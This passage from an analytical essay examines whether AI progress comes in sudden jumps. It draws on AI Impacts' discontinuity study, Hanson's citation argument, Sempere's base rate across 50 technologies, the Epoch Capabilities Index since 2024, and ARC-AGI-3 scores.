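Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes fast-moving fields look smoother. Chess programs usually gained 50 Elo points a year, so a jump worth a century of progress would have been 5,000 points. That was never a realistic possibility, since the best programs gained fewer than 2,000 points in total between 1984 and 2021.

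Another useful measure is the share of all progress that came from jumps. AI Impacts found that robust discontinuities of a century or more accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. The chess jump of 2008 was only four years ahead of trend, but its 250 to 300 points were 13 to 15% of the total gain up to 2021. By this measure, chess doesn't look unusually smooth. The comparison is rough because part of the 2008 jump came from new computers, and because a series with few data points tends to have larger steps.

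AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the study was complete, reviews arguments that AI progress is especially likely to jump as AI approaches human-level ability. It finds none of them convincing but leaves the question open. One argument was that AlphaZero broke the trend in how well a single system could play several games. AI Impacts replied that perhaps nobody had tried hard to improve that metric before. Even if AlphaZero was a real jump, one jump among many areas of AI would barely change the expected rate of jumps.

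AI Impacts would give more weight to a jump on a metric that people had already worked to improve. AlphaFold 2 meets that condition much better than AlphaZero, since many groups had spent years trying to raise the same score. However, AlphaFold 2 was only about one to three years ahead of the most recent trend.

### Hanson's argument from citations

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress comes in large lumps. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a single big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are. He thought two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and he saw no sign that computer science was different.

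Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Larger advances tend to receive more citations, so a field whose progress comes in larger lumps should have a more unequal distribution of citations. In most disciplines, though, the distribution has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its papers should depart from this shape. Hanson expected that they would not, but he did not present citation data for machine learning.

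Hanson himself raised the objection that researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field, regardless of how large each advance is. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 10, 9 and 8 units, and those in another are worth 1,000, 10 and 1. If the best paper in each field gets 500 citations, the second 200 and the third 100, both fields have the same citation counts even though the second is far lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence for it. He later suggested that data on the value of patents might be a more direct test.

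The research he cites gives another reason for doubt, which is that papers with many citations are more likely to attract new ones. This could produce a similar citation distribution in every field, whatever the size of the underlying advances. Citation data would still be useful if machine learning's distribution were unusual, but a distribution like those of other fields would be little evidence of how lumpy the field is.

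A reader of Hanson's post made a different objection, that even if individual contributions to AI are small, the first system to combine enough of them could be a large jump. The reader's example was the first nuclear bomb, which combined many small improvements. None of them alone produced a nuclear explosion, but together they took the maximum yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

### Sempere's base rate from 50 technologies

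In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere, who works on forecasting, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not chosen them for sudden progress. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which means 24% of the technologies had a big one.

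To estimate how many would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, Sempere assumed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust. That gives four out of 50, or 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. He also calculated how long big discontinuities took to arrive in the technologies that had them, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average, leaving out printing, was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year.

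These figures depend heavily on Sempere's judgement. He mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article instead of collecting measurements, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. A commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' study provided a partial check. AI Impacts had already measured seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and it found discontinuities in only three, though all three were large and robust. Applying that ratio to Sempere's 12 gives about five out of 50, close to his estimate.

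The commenter also pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies, while others, such as condoms, are a single product. A broad category has more chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology could be lower. Sempere checked this and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, but fifty technologies are too few to rule out a difference.

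For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to 30% that it is a technology that jumps, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if it is. He says he did not do this in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity for language models. This is a weak reason, because GPT-3's loss and compute were close to their trends. At 2% a year, a technology would go ten years without a jump 82% of the time, so a decade with no large, robust discontinuity should lower Sempere's 30% only to about 26%.

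### What the six AI cases can add

The six cases alone are not enough to calculate a rate, because nobody has counted the AI trends they came from. If two of them were real jumps of more than ten years and researchers had tracked 100 comparable trends, the rate would be 2% per trend over the decade. With 1,000 trends, it would be 0.2%. Sempere gives a similar warning about the steamship Great Eastern in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Someone had suggested the ship to him because it was surprisingly large, so it was weak evidence of how often ships make such jumps.

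It is also unremarkable that none of the six contains a robust century-long jump. At AI Impacts' rate of 1.4% per data point, six random results would include at least one only 8% of the time. But people remember these six because they seemed sudden, so they should be more likely than ordinary results to contain large jumps. Their modest leads are therefore somewhat more informative than those of random results, but only about metrics that somebody had already measured. They are hardly evidence about abilities like few-shot learning, which had no earlier series.

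The cases are better evidence of when jumps occur, such as after a well-funded newcomer arrives, than of how often they occur. A forecaster could therefore raise the estimated chance of a jump in similar fields without changing the estimate for AI as a whole.

### A faster trend since 2024

A broad index of AI progress can bring the comparison up to 2026 without relying on famous results. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks. On its scale, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

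Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a change of pace in April 2024, as Ho and colleagues did. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. The later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the change could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so it could detect a change of pace but not a sudden jump in the score.

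A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, allowed for both. It separated reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, from earlier kinds of model. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024. The best score among other models had risen by about 6.4 points a year, so the faster pace has lasted about two years.

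The two fitted lines also show a small jump. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the best model scored 162.5, about three years ahead of the old line. Most of that lead came from faster progress in the years after the first result, as with image recognition after 2012.

The individual steps were small by AI Impacts' standards. The largest step after September 2024 came that December, when OpenAI's o1 scored 6.0 points more than its predecessor, o1-mini. That gain took three months and equaled almost a year's progress at the old pace. None of the next 11 record-setting models, up to June 2026, beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months' progress at the new pace.

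Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well each would have predicted later results. Three of its four measures sped up: the index itself, a combined mathematics score, and the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with a jump between the lines and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. On any single measure, some smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence that it did so abruptly.

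The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. The three measures that showed it mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

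### ARC-AGI-3 and the steady index

While the index rose steadily, scores on one new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, jumped. It is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score when it was released in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

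The ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5, but the index shows little sign of such a leap. It rose 6.6 points, from 155.0 to 161.6, in the five and a half months between the two releases, which is in line with the usual 14 points a year.

Both can be true because the index uses the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, which is steepest in the middle:

> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

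C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply the score rises with C. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The last column of the table lists α(C − D), the distance from that halfway point, for each ARC-AGI-3 score.

| Model | Date of score | ARC-AGI-3, % | Distance from halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2 | −0.8 |
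| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7 | 0.5 |

If the formula fits this benchmark, the rise from 30.2% to 62.7% required less than a third of the capability gain that the rise from 0.5% to 30.2% did. Progress would then have been about one unit a month in both periods, with no break. Even in percentage points, Astra was only about three months ahead of the pace from March to July. The sudden part was the rise from near zero, which has no earlier trend to compare it with.

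Changing the test conditions can also produce a jump in scores. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September, so only the standard score belongs in the series.

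### How much of the smoothness is built in

Combining benchmarks removes many jumps by design. Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so the index needs new, harder ones to replace them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven that were added in the middle of that year. At any time, only some benchmarks are on the steep part of their curve, and a jump on one has a limited effect on a score that also depends on many others.

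The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true and that they made the assumption for simplicity. The index is a poor tool for finding jumps in particular abilities because it would count a sudden, large improvement at one kind of task as a small general improvement.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the index can rank models, but that nobody knows whether equal gains in points are equal gains in capability, because the size of a point depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well. He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different one would change small details but leave the broad trend much the same.

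He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day. If progress is slowing but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements would produce large differences in score, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The statistics can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve with the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. The acceleration of 2024 might even be an artefact that affects both the index and METR's time horizon, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence that progress sped up.

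These are good reasons not to take the straight line literally, but the index would still show some jumps. A model that suddenly did much better on most benchmarks would get a much higher score, as o1 did in December 2024, at least while the best models were still well below the maximum scores on those benchmarks. The smooth record since o1 is fairly good evidence against a large jump in general test performance, but much weaker evidence about any single skill.

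### Few large ideas or many small ones

Even if the trend is smooth, a few ideas could account for most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests whether the largest gains in training language models came from a few changes whose benefit depends on scale or from many small ones that help equally at any size. The experiments compare a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The difference between the two transformers measures the combined effect of the later improvements, and the difference between the retro transformer and the LSTM measures the effect of switching to the transformer itself. Training the models at several sizes shows whether either effect grows with compute.

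Suppose a new design is no better than the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would reduce the compute needed by a factor of four at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 64 at 10²⁴ FLOP. If developers take several years to scale up their training, the benefit appears gradually. A graph of the best results could then be smooth even though one invention produced most of the gain.

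There is some evidence that real improvements work this way, such as the poor result of the small transformer in Karpathy's digit-reading experiment. The rule behind Chinchilla later replaced Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and the 2025 paper also finds that the benefit of this change depends on scale.

Hanson's question of whether ideas are lumpy is therefore partly separate from whether trends are lumpy. One important idea can pay off gradually as computers improve, and many small ideas can produce a sudden result when somebody combines them, as happened with the first nuclear bomb. Gains that depend on scale also make it harder to give a single figure for the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. In the invented example, a group that always trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would gain a factor of four from the new design once and nothing after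 that, while the largest developers would keep gaining from it for years.
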